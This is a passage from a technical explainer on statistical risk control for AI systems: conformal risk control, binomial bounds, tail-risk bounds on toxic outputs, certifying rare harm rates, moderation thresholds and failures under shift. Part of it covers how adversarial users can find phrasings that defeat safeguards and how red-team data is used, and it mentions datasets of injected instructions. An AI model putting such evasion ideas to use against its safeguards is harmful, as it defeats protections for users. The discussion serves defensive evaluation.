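| Naive | 100 | 10.1% | 53% | 17% |
| CRC | 99 | 9.99% | 48% | 14% |
| Exact binomial | 87 | 8.8% | 9.2% | 1% |
| Simple Hoeffding | 66 | 6.7% | 0.01% | below 0.01% |

For someone who deploys one threshold, CRC is hardly safer than the naive rule. CRC accepts one fewer miss, which brings the average error rate just below 10%, but nearly half of all calibration sets still give an error rate above the limit. The excess is usually small, and only about one CRC threshold in ten has a true error rate above 11.2%.

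Vovk states that conformal prediction automatically has a high-probability guarantee as well as one that holds on average. If the calibration set has 1,000 examples, a conformal predictor whose error rate is at most 10% on average also has an error rate of at most 11.2% with probability 90%. A simpler version of the result, based on Hoeffding's inequality, gives a limit of 13.4%.

Vovk tested a spam filter with a 5% error limit, using 999 emails for calibration and 1,000 for testing. Over eight random splits, the measured error rate ranged from 4.1% to 7.7% and averaged 5.75%. Some of that variation came from the test emails, and Vovk notes that other random splits usually gave fewer errors.

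These calculations need a calibration set that was not used in training. Vovk left open whether conformal methods that use all the data for both training and calibration have a similar guarantee. Ten years later, *Training-conditional coverage for distribution-free predictive inference* (2022) reported that such finite-sample results were known only for the split version, and examined other methods.

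### The exact binomial rule as stricter conformal prediction

The average error rate of the exact binomial rule is 88/1001, or 8.79%. A developer who runs CRC with a limit of 8.8% accepts up to 87 misses, and so deploys the same threshold. Hulsman proves this equivalence in general for 0-or-1 losses. A developer can therefore get the high-probability guarantee from conformal prediction software by changing only the error limit. The limit should be (k+1)/(n+1), where k is the largest number of misses that the exact binomial bound allows.

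For other losses, the two guarantees are harder to convert into each other. Hulsman shows that any procedure with a coverage guarantee at α and δ has an average error rate of at most α + δ − αδ. If α and δ are both 10%, this bound is 19%, because the argument covers the worst case, in which the predictor is wrong every time after an unlucky calibration. The same argument works for any loss between 0 and 1.

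Conversely, Markov's inequality converts a limit on the average into a high-probability limit. If the expected risk is at most 1%, the chance that the risk exceeds 10% is at most one in ten. A developer could get this guarantee by running CRC with a limit of αδ = 1%, but could then accept only 9 misses among 1,000 photographs. Neither conversion is useful when a direct bound is available.

### Polyps and the noise in the test set

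Angelopoulos and colleagues tested CRC on the polyp task from the previous section, again with 1,000 calibration images and a 10% limit. Over 1,000 random splits, the risk on the other 781 images had a mean of 0.0987 and a standard deviation of 0.0114.

The mean is just below the limit, as the theory predicts. Three more experiments gave similar results, with larger calibration sets:

| Task | Calibration examples | Limit | Mean risk |
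|---|---|---|---|
| Finding objects in photographs | 4,000 | 10% | 9.96% |
| Classifying photographs in a hierarchy | 30,000 | 5% | 4.99% |
| Answering questions | 2,500 | 30% | 29.96% |

The standard deviation in the polyp experiment overstates how much the true risk varies, because measuring the risk on only 781 test images adds noise. The variance of the measured risk is roughly proportional to 1/1000 + 1/781, where the first term comes from calibration and the second from testing. Calibration therefore accounts for about 44% of the variance, so the true risk has a standard deviation of about 0.75 percentage points instead of 1.14. With a mean of 9.87%, the true risk would still exceed 10% in roughly four out of ten calibration sets.

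The same noise can make a valid high-probability method appear to fail. Suppose a researcher checks the exact binomial rule with 1,000 test photographs for each calibration set. The true error rate is above 10% for 9.2% of calibration sets, but the measured rate is above 10% for about 16%. Hulsman warns that counting violations this way gives a biased estimate of δ, and derives the distribution that the count should be compared with.

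### Using up the remaining slack

CRC's mean risk is usually a little below α. In *A uniform improvement to conformal risk control via a generalization of e-closure*, Bai and Ramdas (October 2026) showed how to recover some of this slack.

For any group of n+1 examples, we can leave out each one in turn, run CRC on the other n, and record the loss on the example left out. CRC is valid because these n+1 losses average at most α. For most groups the average is strictly lower, so part of the permitted loss goes unused. In a step they call *recertification*, Bai and Ramdas calculate the unused part for every group that the calibration set and a possible new example could form, then spread it over the n+1 positions. This often allows a smaller λ. The new threshold is never more conservative than CRC's on any calibration set, and the average guarantee still holds for all exchangeable data.

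They tested it on CIFAR-100, a collection of small images in 100 classes, with 50 calibration images and a 15% limit. Across 300 splits, repeated recertification raised the mean risk from 14.21% to 14.95% and cut the average prediction set from 10.77 classes to 8.92.

The improvement matters most for small calibration sets. Under the conditions of the tightness theorem, CRC's slack is at most 2B/(n+1), where B is the largest possible loss and n is the number of calibration examples. If B is 1, that is 3.9 percentage points with 50 examples and 0.2 points with 1,000. Recertification requires extra computation and knowledge of the whole family of possible losses. It doesn't make a single deployed threshold any safer, because a mean closer to the limit generally makes that threshold's expected loss more likely to exceed the limit.

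### Why CRC fails when the loss can rise

The CRC proof uses monotonicity in one step, to infer from λ̂ ≥ λ′ that the loss at λ̂ is no higher than the loss at λ′. If the loss can rise with λ, λ̂ ≥ λ′ still holds, but the loss at λ̂ may be higher than the loss at λ′.

Angelopoulos and colleagues give an example where the guarantee fails. Suppose there are 1,000 candidate settings, and at each of them every example has a 30% chance of a loss of 1, independently of the other settings. A final setting always has zero loss. With 20 calibration examples and a 10% limit, CRC takes the first setting with at most one loss. Each bad setting has only a 0.8% chance of passing, but with 1,000 of them at least one almost certainly does. The expected loss is then about 30%, three times the limit. With worse settings and enough of them, the expected loss can get arbitrarily close to the maximum.

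This is an extreme case of the selection effect from the first section, and CRC has no margin to absorb it.

One simple repair replaces each example's loss at λ with its worst loss at λ or any more cautious setting. The new loss is monotone and never lower than the real one, so CRC is valid again. Angelopoulos and colleagues warn that this works well only if the original loss is nearly monotone. In the photograph-labelling example from the fourth section, the real false discovery rate at λ = 0.5 is 8.3%, but the repaired risk is 12.5% because it still counts the park photographs' loss of one half at λ = 0.3. CRC would therefore stop before λ = 0.2 and miss the better setting.

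### The 2026 repairs

Three papers from 2026 extend average guarantees to non-monotone losses without this replacement, but all of them have to compensate for the selection effect.

#### Rules that hardly change when one example is removed

*Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (Angelopoulos, 2026) compares the rule applied to n examples with a reference rule applied to all n+1, including the new one. The rule is *β-stable* if, when each example is left out in turn, its average loss on the omitted examples exceeds the reference rule's by at most β. A β-stable rule has an expected loss of at most α if the reference rule's expected loss is at most α − β. For monotone losses, CRC is stable with β = 0, which gives the original theorem.

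For general bounded losses on a grid, Angelopoulos proves that the excess over α shrinks roughly as 1/√n. The rate can improve to 1/n if the loss changes smoothly and the measured risk crosses α steeply at one point, without coming close to α at any smaller setting.

The method also covers the selective risk, the error rate among answered inputs. The loss is

1{answered and wrong} − α · 1{answered} + α,

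where 1{…} is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. Its expected value is at most α exactly when the selective risk is at most α. Correct answers lower this loss and wrong ones raise it, so it is not monotone. Let K be the largest number of places that the chosen cut-off moves in the sorted list of scores when the developer removes one example. The rule is then stable with

β = 2 · max(α, 1−α) · E[K] / (n+1).

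With 1,000 examples, a 10% limit and an average K of 5, β is 0.9 percentage points. K is small if the error rate among the answered inputs crosses the limit quickly as the cut-off moves, and large if it stays near the limit over a wide range of cut-offs.

This has two problems in practice. First, Angelopoulos suggests estimating the average K by resampling the calibration data, but this estimate has no finite-sample guarantee. Second, Angelopoulos states that the selective risk exceeds α by at most β, but Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026) point out in *Stability-Compensated Threshold Calibration for Selection-Conditioned Risk Control in Large Language Models* that β limits an average over all inputs, including declined ones. The limit on the excess error rate among answers is β divided by the answer rate. In the example, the excess could be 1.5 points if the system answers 60% of inputs, and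 9 points if it answers 10%.

#### A price for every grid of settings

Aldirawi, Li and Guo (2026), in *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses*, use the ordinary CRC rule on a grid of m settings and calculate how far the expected loss can exceed α. They assume i.i.d. examples and a last setting whose true risk is at most α. The excess is then at most

D = B√(ln(2m)/(2n)) + B/(2√(2n ln(2m))).

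For 100 settings and a largest loss of 1, D is 5.6 percentage points with 1,000 examples, 1.8 with 10,000 and 0.6 with 100,000. Doubling the number of settings hardly changes D. The developer can keep the expected loss below α by running CRC with the limit α − D, provided that the last setting's true risk is below α − D.

They also prove that the excess can be of order √(ln(m)/n) for the CRC rule, so a better proof could improve only the constants. CRC therefore loses the advantage of its 1/n correction when losses are non-monotone.

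In the running example with 100 settings, the developer would run CRC with a limit of 4.4% and accept at most 42 misses. Learn then Test with a Bonferroni correction and exact binomial p-values accepts up to 71, with a 10% chance of failure. Its guarantee holds with high probability, but it can also provide one that holds on average. If the developer lowers the risk limit to 9% and the failure probability to 1%, the expected error rate is at most 9% + 1% × 91%, or about 9.9%, provided there is a fallback setting with a risk of at most 9%. This stricter version still accepts up to 57 misses.

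That comparison favours Learn then Test because it uses the exact binomial bound, which applies only to 0-or-1 losses, while D comes from Hoeffding's inequality and covers any bounded loss. With simple Hoeffding p-values, the stricter version would accept only 22 misses. Aldirawi and colleagues derive corrections that use the measured variance, which should narrow the gap when losses vary little.

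#### A counterexample for selective error

*Linear Expectation Constraints* (LEC), an earlier method by several of the same researchers as the stability-compensated paper, applies a CRC-style correction to the selective risk. It chooses the cut-off that answers the most inputs while meeting this condition on the calibration set:

wrong answers + 1 ≤ α × answers.

In November 2026, Wang and colleagues showed that this rule can exceed its limit. They constructed a population with four bands of confidence scores and calculated the selective risk exactly for 25 calibration examples and a 20% limit. The average risk over calibration sets was 20.80%.

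The excess is only 0.8 points, but one exact violation disproves a guarantee meant to hold for all populations. The "+1" accounts for the unknown new example, as in CRC, but not for the developer's search among cut-offs that can pass by luck.

Their corrected method, SC-LEC, starts from a safe cut-off called the *anchor*. The developer uses separate labelled data to certify the anchor's margin, which is

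η = answer rate × (α − selective risk).

The developer may then lower the cut-off past at most h more calibration examples, as long as the anchor's margin covers the worst that could happen. A new input falls among those extra places with probability at most h/(n+1), and answering it wrongly adds at most 1−α to the expected loss. In the simpler of their two versions, the condition is

(1−α)h ≤ (n+1)η(1−q),

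where q is a small allowance for the chance that the anchor looks unsafe on the calibration set.

This can be very conservative because the formula assumes that every extra answer could be wrong. Suppose the limit is 10% and the anchor answers half of all inputs with a 6% error rate, which gives it a margin of 2 percentage points. With 1,000 calibration examples, q is at most about 8% and h is 20, so the developer can raise the answer rate by only about 2 percentage points.

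Wang and colleagues tested the method on three sets of questions with four language models. On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, with a 20% limit, a 32-billion-parameter model answered 67.3% of questions at the anchor and 77.5% after the expansion. Its error rate among answers was 7.8%. The uncorrected LEC rule answered nearly every question with an error rate of 16.0%, still below the limit. On TriviaQA, where the models made more mistakes, LEC's error rates were between 19.9% and 20.2%. SC-LEC allowed one model to answer only 0.4% of questions there, compared with 34.7% under LEC. The counterexample is therefore more a problem for LEC's proof than for these systems.

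Two versions of Learn then Test answered more questions than SC-LEC in 51 of 60 combinations of model, dataset and limit, tied with it in three and answered fewer in six. SC-LEC's guarantee is also weaker than Learn then Test's. It limits the selective risk only on average over the final calibration sets, and it holds only with probability 1−δ over the data used to certify the anchor.

### Which guarantee suits which use

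Suppose a company sells the image classifier to 500 hospitals and calibrates it separately at each one on 1,000 local photographs. If the company cares about the total number of errors, CRC suits it. The expected error rate across all hospitals is 9.99%, because hospitals with low error rates offset those with high ones. The exact binomial rule would lower the expected rate to 8.8%, but with larger sets than the company's limit requires.

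A single hospital has no such offset. Under CRC, about 240 of the 500 hospitals would have a true error rate above 10%, compared with about 46 under the exact binomial rule. Classifying a million photographs does not average out the chance error in a hospital's calibration, because the same threshold applies to all of them. The high-probability guarantee is the relevant one for a system that a developer calibrates once and then leaves in use, or that a regulator approves on the basis of one calibration set.

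CRC has the greatest advantage when the calibration set is small. With a 10% limit, it can accept a threshold after 9 error-free examples, while the exact binomial bound needs 22 at δ = 10%. The difference can be larger for losses that are not 0 or 1. In the protein experiment from the previous section, CRC accepts a measured loss of up to 1.54 ångströms, while the sharper Hoeffding formula accepts up to about 0.3.

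This does not give the developer more information about the deployed threshold. With 9 error-free examples, the expected error rate is 10%, but one calibration set in ten gives a true error rate above 22.6%. According to Vovk, developers with little data have to settle for the average guarantee or give up on formal guarantees. With a few hundred examples or more, the high-probability guarantee is much less restrictive.

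CRC can control several risks at once if all of them fall as the same λ grows. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that the developer can calculate λ̂ for each risk and deploy the largest, which keeps each expected loss within its own limit without further correction. If some risks rise while others fall, or the developer has to tune several settings together, Learn then Test is the better choice. It handles both cases directly, and adapting CRC to them requires corrections of a similar size.

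For a 0-or-1 loss with one threshold, the developer can also choose a rule between the two. Accepting 93 misses among the 1,000 photographs gives an average error rate of 9.4% and a 25% chance that the deployed threshold's error rate is above 10%. The Beta distribution gives both figures for any number of accepted misses, so the developer can weigh them against set size before looking at the calibration data.

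## Can rare or severe harms from generative models be bounded this way?

Suppose a chatbot gives a vicious answer to one user in a hundred and harmless answers to the rest. If the vicious answers score 1 for toxicity and the others 0, its average loss is 1%, well under a 10% limit. Zollo, Morrill and colleagues (2023) warn in *Prompt Risk Control* that choosing a chatbot's instructions by their average score can lead to unexpectedly bad responses for the worst-off users.

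To limit rare or severe harms, a developer can either bound the losses in the worst part of the distribution or count every harmful answer as a loss of 1 and certify that such answers are very rare. Both methods work when examples are drawn independently from a fixed source, but the second needs thousands of labels, and neither covers users who deliberately seek harmful answers.

### Quantiles and tail averages

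The *quantile risk* at level β, which financiers call value at risk, is the smallest loss that at least a share β of outputs do not exceed. The *conditional value at risk* (CVaR) at level β is the average loss over the worst 1−β of outputs. If Q(p) is the loss at quantile p, then

CVaR_β = (1/(1−β)) × ∫ Q(p) dp, with p running from β to 1.

Suppose ten outputs from a chatbot have toxicity scores of 0, 0, 0, 0, 0.01, 0.01, 0.02, 0.06, 0.10 and 0.80. Their mean is 0.10. The 90% quantile is the ninth score, also 0.10. The CVaR at 90% is the average of the worst tenth, here the single output that scored 0.80. At 80% it is the average of the worst two, 0.45. A second chatbot that scores 0.10 every time has the same mean and the same 90% quantile, but its CVaR is 0.10 at both levels.

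Limiting one quantile needs no new method. The 90% quantile is at most 0.05 exactly when at most 10% of outputs score above 0.05. The developer can therefore give each output above 0.05 a loss of 1 and use the exact binomial bound, which allows up to 87 such outputs among 1,000 in the running example. However, the limit does not reflect how bad those outputs are.

*Quantile Risk Control* (Snell, Zollo and colleagues, 2022) developed bounds for quantiles and related measures from the sorted losses. Zollo and colleagues then used these bounds and 3,500 examples to choose among 20 sets of instructions for a chatbot with 11 billion parameters. They required at least 92.5% of responses to score no more than 0.05 for toxicity, with δ at 5%. The instructions with the highest helpfulness score broke this limit on test data, while the most helpful of the certified ones met it. The limit still allows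 up to 7.5% of responses to be arbitrarily toxic.

### A band around the whole distribution

To bound a CVaR, the developer needs upper limits on many quantiles at once. The Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz (DKW) inequality provides them. With probability at least 1−δ, the measured and true shares of outputs at or below any given loss differ by at most

ε = √(ln(2/δ) / 2n),

for all losses simultaneously. With 1,000 examples and δ = 10%, ε is 3.9 percentage points. The true 90% quantile is then at most the measured 93.9% quantile, or the 939th smallest loss. The exact binomial bound for that one quantile uses the 913th.

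The developer substitutes these upper limits for the true quantiles in the CVaR formula. The band gives no limit for the top 3.9% of the distribution, so the developer has to assume the maximum loss of 1 there. Therefore, even if all 1,000 outputs score zero, the bound on the average of the worst tenth is 0.39.

The Berk–Jones band is much narrower at the ends. It uses the Beta distribution from the previous section to describe the share of the population below each of the n sorted losses. Each point gets the same small failure probability, chosen so that the whole band fails with probability δ. With δ = 10% and 1,000 points, dividing δ equally among the points would limit the share of the population above the largest observed loss to 0.92%. Berk–Jones does at least as well because it accounts for the overlap between failures at different points. With 1,000 zero scores, it therefore bounds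 the average of the worst tenth below 0.1.

Both bands are valid for every weighting of the quantiles at once, which makes them wider than necessary for any one measure. For a CVaR there is a simpler option. For any cut-off c,

CVaR_β ≤ c + (average of max(L − c, 0)) / (1−β),

because the excess over c in the worst outputs cannot be larger than the total excess. The average on the right is an ordinary risk, so a developer who fixes c in advance can use the betting bound or the sharper Hoeffding bound. With 1,000 zero scores and c = 0, the latter gives 0.023. The inequality becomes an equality when c is the true β quantile, so a good guess at that quantile from separate data costs little.

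### Conformal tail risk control for language models

Chen, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Tail Risk Control for Large Language Model Alignment*, applied these ideas to a filter for toxic responses. The language model generates several responses to each prompt, and an automatic scorer removes those that score λ or more. The loss is the worst human toxicity rating among the remaining responses, or zero if none remain and the system declines to answer. Raising λ can only add responses, so the loss never falls as λ grows, and the developer can run the reversed search from the second section with an upper bound on the CVaR.

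As with a poor classifier, a scorer that disagrees with people makes the filter wasteful, but the guarantee still holds because the loss is calculated from the human ratings.

Chen and colleagues compared the two bands with a less conservative bound based on *L-statistics*, which are weighted sums of sorted observations. Their bound is the measured CVaR plus z·σ̂/√n, where z is the 1−δ quantile of the standard normal distribution. To get σ̂, they raise every loss below the measured β quantile to that quantile, take the standard deviation of the result and divide by 1−β. This bound is the tail version of the normal approximation from the third section. Its theorem holds only as the number of examples goes to infinity, although they describe their control as finite-sample.

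The experiment used 10,000 prompts, with 40 responses to each from LLaMA 2 7B, and set aside 60% of the prompts for calibration. The tail was the worst 50%, 25% or 10% of responses, and the limit on its average toxicity ranged from 0.15 to 0.35, with δ set to 5%. All three methods kept the tail's average toxicity within the limit on the test prompts. The L-statistic bound came closest to the limit, and its advantage grew as the tail became smaller.

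The "human" ratings of these responses came from a toxicity classifier called Detoxify rather than people, and a version of Detoxify retrained on biased data served as the automatic scorer. The experiment therefore tests the statistical method, but not whether the system protects people from toxic text.

Filtering requires extra sampling. If a share q of the responses to a prompt pass the filter, the system needs 1/q attempts on average to find one. A few difficult prompts can account for most of the attempts. If 99 prompts pass at the first attempt and one needs 1,000 attempts on average, the overall average is about 11 attempts per prompt. The L-statistic bound needed the fewest attempts, and all methods needed fewer when the automatic scorer agreed better with the "human" ratings. Chen and colleagues suggest sampling until a response passes, but the calibration counts a prompt with no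 passing candidates as harmless. To keep the guarantee, the system should decline to respond if none passes within the number of candidates used in calibration.

Shi, Xi and colleagues (2026), in *Occupancy-based Quantile Risk Control*, tested the L-statistic bound on images and text with only 200 calibration examples. It kept the CVaR within the limit in about 84% of 1,000 runs, which they count as a failure. Some of that shortfall may be noise from measuring the CVaR on 500 test examples. With these sample sizes, a method that holds exactly 90% of the time for the true risk would appear to hold in only about 86% of runs. The Berk–Jones bound held in every run but was very conservative.

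Their own method has a finite-sample guarantee. The 200 sorted losses divide the range of possible losses into 201 intervals, and every way of distributing 500 future losses among these intervals is equally likely. The method rounds each future loss up to the top of its interval, then finds a CVaR that only a share δ of the arrangements exceed. On MS-COCO, it averaged 3.3 labels per photograph, compared with 6.8 for Berk–Jones. The guarantee covers the measured CVaR of a future batch of a given size, not the true CVaR of the source.

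### Certifying a harm rate of 1 in 1,000

For some harms, such as instructions for a weapon, the developer cares about whether they occur at all. The loss is then 0 or 1, and the zero-error formula from the third section gives the number of examples. To certify a rate of at most 1 in 1,000 with δ = 5%, the developer needs

ln(0.05) / ln(0.999) ≈ 2,995

harm-free outputs. A common shortcut is that n harm-free examples give an upper bound of about 3/n at this δ. A limit of 1 in a million therefore takes about three million outputs.

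One observed harm raises the required number of outputs from 2,995 to 4,742, and two raise it to 6,294. If the developer stops at 2,995 outputs with one harm, the upper bound on the harm rate is about 0.16%, or 1 in 630.

A developer who sees one harm may want to continue to 4,742 outputs and test again, but that gives an unsafe system a second chance to pass. If the true rate is just above 1 in 1,000, the chance of passing at least one of the two tests is about 7.6%, not 5%. To avoid this, the developer has to plan for both tests in advance and divide δ between them, or use the betting method, which allows checks after every example.

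A safe system can also fail the test. If its true rate is 1 in 10,000, a tenth of the limit, it still has a 26% chance of producing at least one harm in 2,995 outputs. At a true rate of 1 in 2,000, that chance is 78%. The developer can make such failures less likely by planning a larger test that allows a few harms.

Whether 1 in 1,000 is low enough depends on how many people use the system. At a million responses a day, it allows 1,000 harmful ones.

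### Thresholds for moderation and agent safety

Late-2026 applications mostly certify much higher rates. Messoudi and Mansar (2026), in *Calibration and Risk-Budgeted Decisions with System One Models*, studied models that return a score between 0 and 1 instead of text. In moderation, the system allows an input if its score is below a threshold and blocks it otherwise. They limited the share of harmful inputs among those allowed. This share is the selective risk with blocking in place of declining, so they used Learn then Test with exact binomial p-values and fixed-sequence testing.

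The experiments used 47 combinations of model and dataset at six limits from 5% to 50%, with δ set to 10%. The datasets covered harmful prompts, hidden instructions meant to take over a model, records of AI agents' actions, and document search.

| Rule for the threshold | Settings with a measurable result | Exceeded the limit on test data |
|---|---|---|
| Treat the score as a probability | 250 | 42.0% |
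| Use the measured error alone | 209 | 51.7% |
| Learn then Test | 153 | 7.8% |

Learn then Test returned no threshold in the other 129 of 282 settings. Those count as safe under its guarantee, so the failure rate to compare with δ is 12 of 282, or about 4%. At a 5% limit, it certified only 10 of the 47 combinations, and none of those exceeded the limit.

Certification can make a system less strict. On one set of prompts with a 15% limit, a threshold set by treating the scores of a model called Jev as probabilities let through 68.7% of harmless prompts, while the certified threshold let through 96.8%. Of the prompts the certified threshold allowed, 12.8% were harmful. Because 44% of the test prompts were harmful, that amounts to about 18% of all harmful prompts.

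The results for agents were similar. With 250 calibration records and a 15% limit, a small fine-tuned model accepted 89.3% of the safe records, and 14.6% of the records it accepted were unsafe. At a 5% limit, only one of seven models received a certificate, and it accepted 39.7% of the safe records. No dataset had more than 1,051 calibration examples, which is too few to certify an error rate of 1 in 1,000 at δ = 10%. That would take 2,302 accepted examples without an error.

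### Failure rates of robot policies

For robots, each example is a whole attempt at a task, with a loss of 1 if it fails. *Risk-Controlled Test-Time Adaptation for Vision-Language-Action Models* (Liu, Haghbayan and colleagues, 2026) applies this to models that turn camera images and written instructions into movements. An expert supplies the simulated robot's next action whenever the robot's estimated uncertainty is above a threshold. The researchers tested ten thresholds on 200 calibration attempts, using exact binomial p-values with a Bonferroni correction and δ at 5%.

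The robots met 11 of 12 targets for the success rate, which ranged from 35% to 80%. For one model, average success rose from 62.8% to 72.0%, but the robot asked for help on 49% of its decisions. Calibrating on 400 attempts instead of 50 lowered that share from 55% to 46%, with about the same success rate.

These results are hard to reconcile with the procedure as described. With 200 calibration attempts and ten thresholds, the procedure can certify 80% success only for a threshold with at most 25 failures, which is a measured success rate of at least 87.5%. But in the three settings with an 80% target, the robots succeeded in only 79% to 83% of the evaluation attempts. A threshold with a true success rate of 83% would pass the test only about one time in 20. The calibration attempts may have been easier than the evaluation attempts. If so, the guarantee does not apply to the evaluation attempts.

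GS, Ravi and colleagues (2026), in *CORE-RL*, propose a similar test for buyers who cannot inspect a vendor's control software. They count an episode as a failure if the controller breaks a safety limit or does not finish the task, so that a controller cannot look safe by ending every episode early. They add noise to the controller's sensors and actions, compute the exact binomial bound at each noise level, and map the levels at which the bound is low enough. Each bound holds for one noise level, so a guarantee for the whole map needs a correction for the number of levels.

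Physical trials are expensive, so developers run few of them and the bounds are usually loose. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of the field, gives upper bounds on the failure rate of 13.9% after 20 trials without a failure and 5.8% after 50, both at δ = 5%. It warns that trials may be correlated because they share a setup or an operator. If the 50 trials come from ten sessions, and all the trials in a session succeed or fail together, the developer has only ten independent observations and the upper bound is 26%.

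A certificate can also be less trustworthy than δ suggests. The theorem limits the chance that a developer gets a certificate for an unsafe system, but not the share of certificates that are wrong. *Certified Safety Curation* (2026) measured both for controllers that learn from recorded behaviour, with 200 calibration examples and δ at 10%. In three tasks where the system could not meet the limit, the procedure issued certificates in 0%, 0.4% and 4.7% of calibration draws. These rates are all below δ, but every certificate issued in those tasks was wrong. In general, the share of certificates that are wrong is at most δ divided by the share of draws that produce a certificate. With δ at 10% and certificates from one draw in five, up to half of the certificates could be wrong.

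### When an automatic judge supplies the loss

If Detoxify supplies the toxicity scores, as in the experiment by Zollo and colleagues, the guarantee covers those scores, not whether people would find the responses toxic. If a judge detects 80% of harmful outputs and flags 1 in 1,000 of all outputs, the true harm rate can be as high as 1.25 in 1,000, and it is lower if some of the flags are false alarms. If the judge misses one kind of harm completely, its verdicts put no limit on how often that kind occurs.

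The methods from the sixth section can correct a judge with human labels, but they save few of those labels when harms are very rare. Suppose the judge flags nothing in millions of outputs, and people find no harm in a random sample of n outputs. The judge may be right, but if it is missing harms that occur slightly more often than 1 in 1,000 outputs, the sample would still contain none with a probability of about 0.999ⁿ. A developer therefore needs 2,995 human labels to certify a harm rate of at most 1 in 1,000 with δ = 5%, the same number as without the judge.

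### Users who search for harmful outputs

The guarantee applies to random queries from the same source as the calibration set, but a user who wants a harmful output does not choose queries at random. The simplest attack is to keep trying. If each attempt independently has a 1 in 1,000 chance of producing harm, someone who tries 3,000 times has about a 95% chance of succeeding at least once.

Most attackers can do better by learning from each response. Suppose a particular phrasing always defeats the safeguards, but only one ordinary user in 100,000 would write it. A calibration set of 2,995 queries has only a 3% chance of containing that phrasing, and the certified rate of 1 in 1,000 can still be correct. But an attacker who discovers the phrasing gets a harmful output every time, and so does everyone who copies it. Adding more queries from ordinary users would make the estimated average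 more precise, but it wouldn't limit the success rate of this attack.

Zollo and colleagues tried to account for attacks by using queries from a *red team*, people who deliberately try to make a model misbehave. They had about 40,000 ordinary queries with toxicity scores for the responses and 38,961 red-team queries without scores. They trained a classifier to tell the two kinds apart and used it to select a sample of ordinary queries that resembled the red team's. This assumes that the same query leads to the same distribution of losses in both groups.

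The median toxicity measured on red-team queries was 0.00083, slightly above the uncorrected bound of 0.00078, so that bound failed. The corrected bound of 0.0154 held but was about 19 times the measured value. A bound on the median also allows almost half of the responses to be highly toxic, so it is a weak safeguard against attackers, who need only one toxic response. Zollo and colleagues acknowledge that developers probably cannot sample from a truly adversarial source, because attacks that they could easily anticipate would no longer be adversarial. The corrected bound applies only to users who attack in the same way and in the same proportions as the red team, so it does not cover new kinds of attack.

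## When does the guarantee fail in practice?

A system's error rate can exceed its certified limit through bad luck, with probability at most δ. If a premise of the proof is false, that cap no longer applies, and the right repair depends on which premise failed. The developer may have skipped the bound, the data may have changed, a group may have a higher error rate than the average, the developer may have reused the calibration set, or the system may have changed which cases it receives.

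### Thresholds chosen without a bound

In June 2026, Zhou and Wang audited four rules for deciding which inputs a detector should answer. Each rule picks the cut-off that lets the detector answer the most inputs while keeping the error rate on those inputs within the limit. To judge the error rate, one rule uses only the measured rate. The other three use the Hoeffding, exact binomial and betting upper bounds, with a δ of 10% divided among all the cut-offs.

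The first experiment used artificial scores drawn from two overlapping bell curves, one for inputs the detector gets right and one for inputs it gets wrong. Each of its 100 repetitions used 200 examples for calibration and 5,000 for testing.

| Inputs it gets wrong | Limit | Measured error only: answer rate | Limit exceeded | Exact binomial: answer rate | Limit exceeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
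| 10% | 5% | 84.7% | 49% | 0.8% | 0% |
| 10% | 10% | 98.2% | 9% | 54.5% | 0% |
| 30% | 5% | 40.1% | 73% | 0% | 0% |
| 30% | 20% | 83.1% | 59% | 48.1% | 0% |
| 50% | 5% | 16.8% | 70% | 0% | 0% |
| 50% | 20% | 45.4% | 54% | 4.3% | 0% |

At a 5% limit, the rule without a bound failed in 49% to 73% of repetitions. With nested prediction sets, omitting the bound leads to failure about half the time, but failure can be more frequent here because the error rate among answers is not monotone. The rule did little harm only where the detector could answer nearly everything while staying within the limit.

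The betting bound gave an answer rate of 49.4%, close to the exact bound's 54.5%. The Hoeffding bound gave an answer rate of zero in eight of the nine settings.

The audit then tested real detectors on 50 random splits of each of two datasets. The first had recordings of seven types of machine, half of the recordings from faulty machines, and an error was a missed fault. The detectors for this dataset were weak, ranking a recording of a faulty machine above one of a normal machine only 60% to 65% of the time. The second dataset had 800 real photographs and 700 images from seven AI generators, and an error was a fake accepted as real. Without a bound, the error rate exceeded the limit in 20% to 68% of the sound splits and 34% to 52% of the image splits. With any of the three bounds, it exceeded the limit in at most 2% of splits.

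The repair reduces the number of inputs the detectors answer. At a 20% limit, the image detector answered 10.3% of inputs with the exact bound and 47.2% without a bound, while the sound detectors answered almost none with the exact bound. Fixed-sequence testing can avoid some of this loss because it does not divide δ among the cut-offs.

### Groups missing from the calibration set

Zhou and Wang also tested what happens when the deployed system receives new kinds of input. They created six artificial groups with different error rates and score distributions. In the random splits, all six groups appeared in both the calibration and test sets. In the grouped splits, three groups supplied the calibration data and the other three supplied the test data. The table shows the share of 100 repetitions in which the system exceeded its limit.

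| Rule | Limit | Random split | Grouped split | Grouped split, strictest group's threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact binomial | 5% | 0% | 11% | 0% |
| Exact binomial | 10% | 0% | 27% | 1% |
| Exact binomial | 20% | 1% | 30% | 7% |
| Betting | 10% | 0% | 16% | 0% |
| Betting | 20% | 1% | 29% | 3% |
| Measured error only | 10% | 49% | 49% | 22% |

Across all the limits, the exact and betting bounds failed in at most 1% of random splits and in 9% to 30% of grouped splits. Both kinds of split used the same bounds and data, so the change of groups must have caused the extra failures.

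A few hard groups caused most of the failures on real data. The image detector ranked a fake from the generator GLIDE as more suspicious than a real photograph 98% of the time, but a fake from VQDM only 69% of the time. With a 20% limit, the exact rule never failed when the test set contained at most one of the three hardest generators. It failed in 21% of splits with two of them and in every split with all three. However, a random choice of three generators from the seven would pick all three of the hardest only about 3% of the time. Valves were the hardest of the machines. With a 40% limit, the exact rule failed in 63% of the splits that tested on valves and in none of the others.

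To fix this, Zhou and Wang computed a separate threshold for each calibration group, divided δ among the groups, and deployed the strictest threshold. This reduced the failure rate of the exact and betting bounds to between 0% and 7%. But at a 10% limit, the answer rate under the exact bound fell from 62% to 2%. With δ divided among three groups and 200 cut-offs, each group needs at least 83 error-free answers, and the hardest group rarely has that many. The fix also doesn't guarantee the error rate for new groups, which may be harder than any in the calibration set.

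### Reweighting the calibration set

A developer who knows how the inputs have changed can do better. Under *covariate shift*, the distribution of inputs changes, but the probability of each label for a given input stays the same. In the example from the first section, one photograph in ten was taken at night, and the sets missed the true class for 55% of night photographs and 5% of the rest. If half of the photographs in deployment are taken at night, the error rate rises from 10% to 30%.

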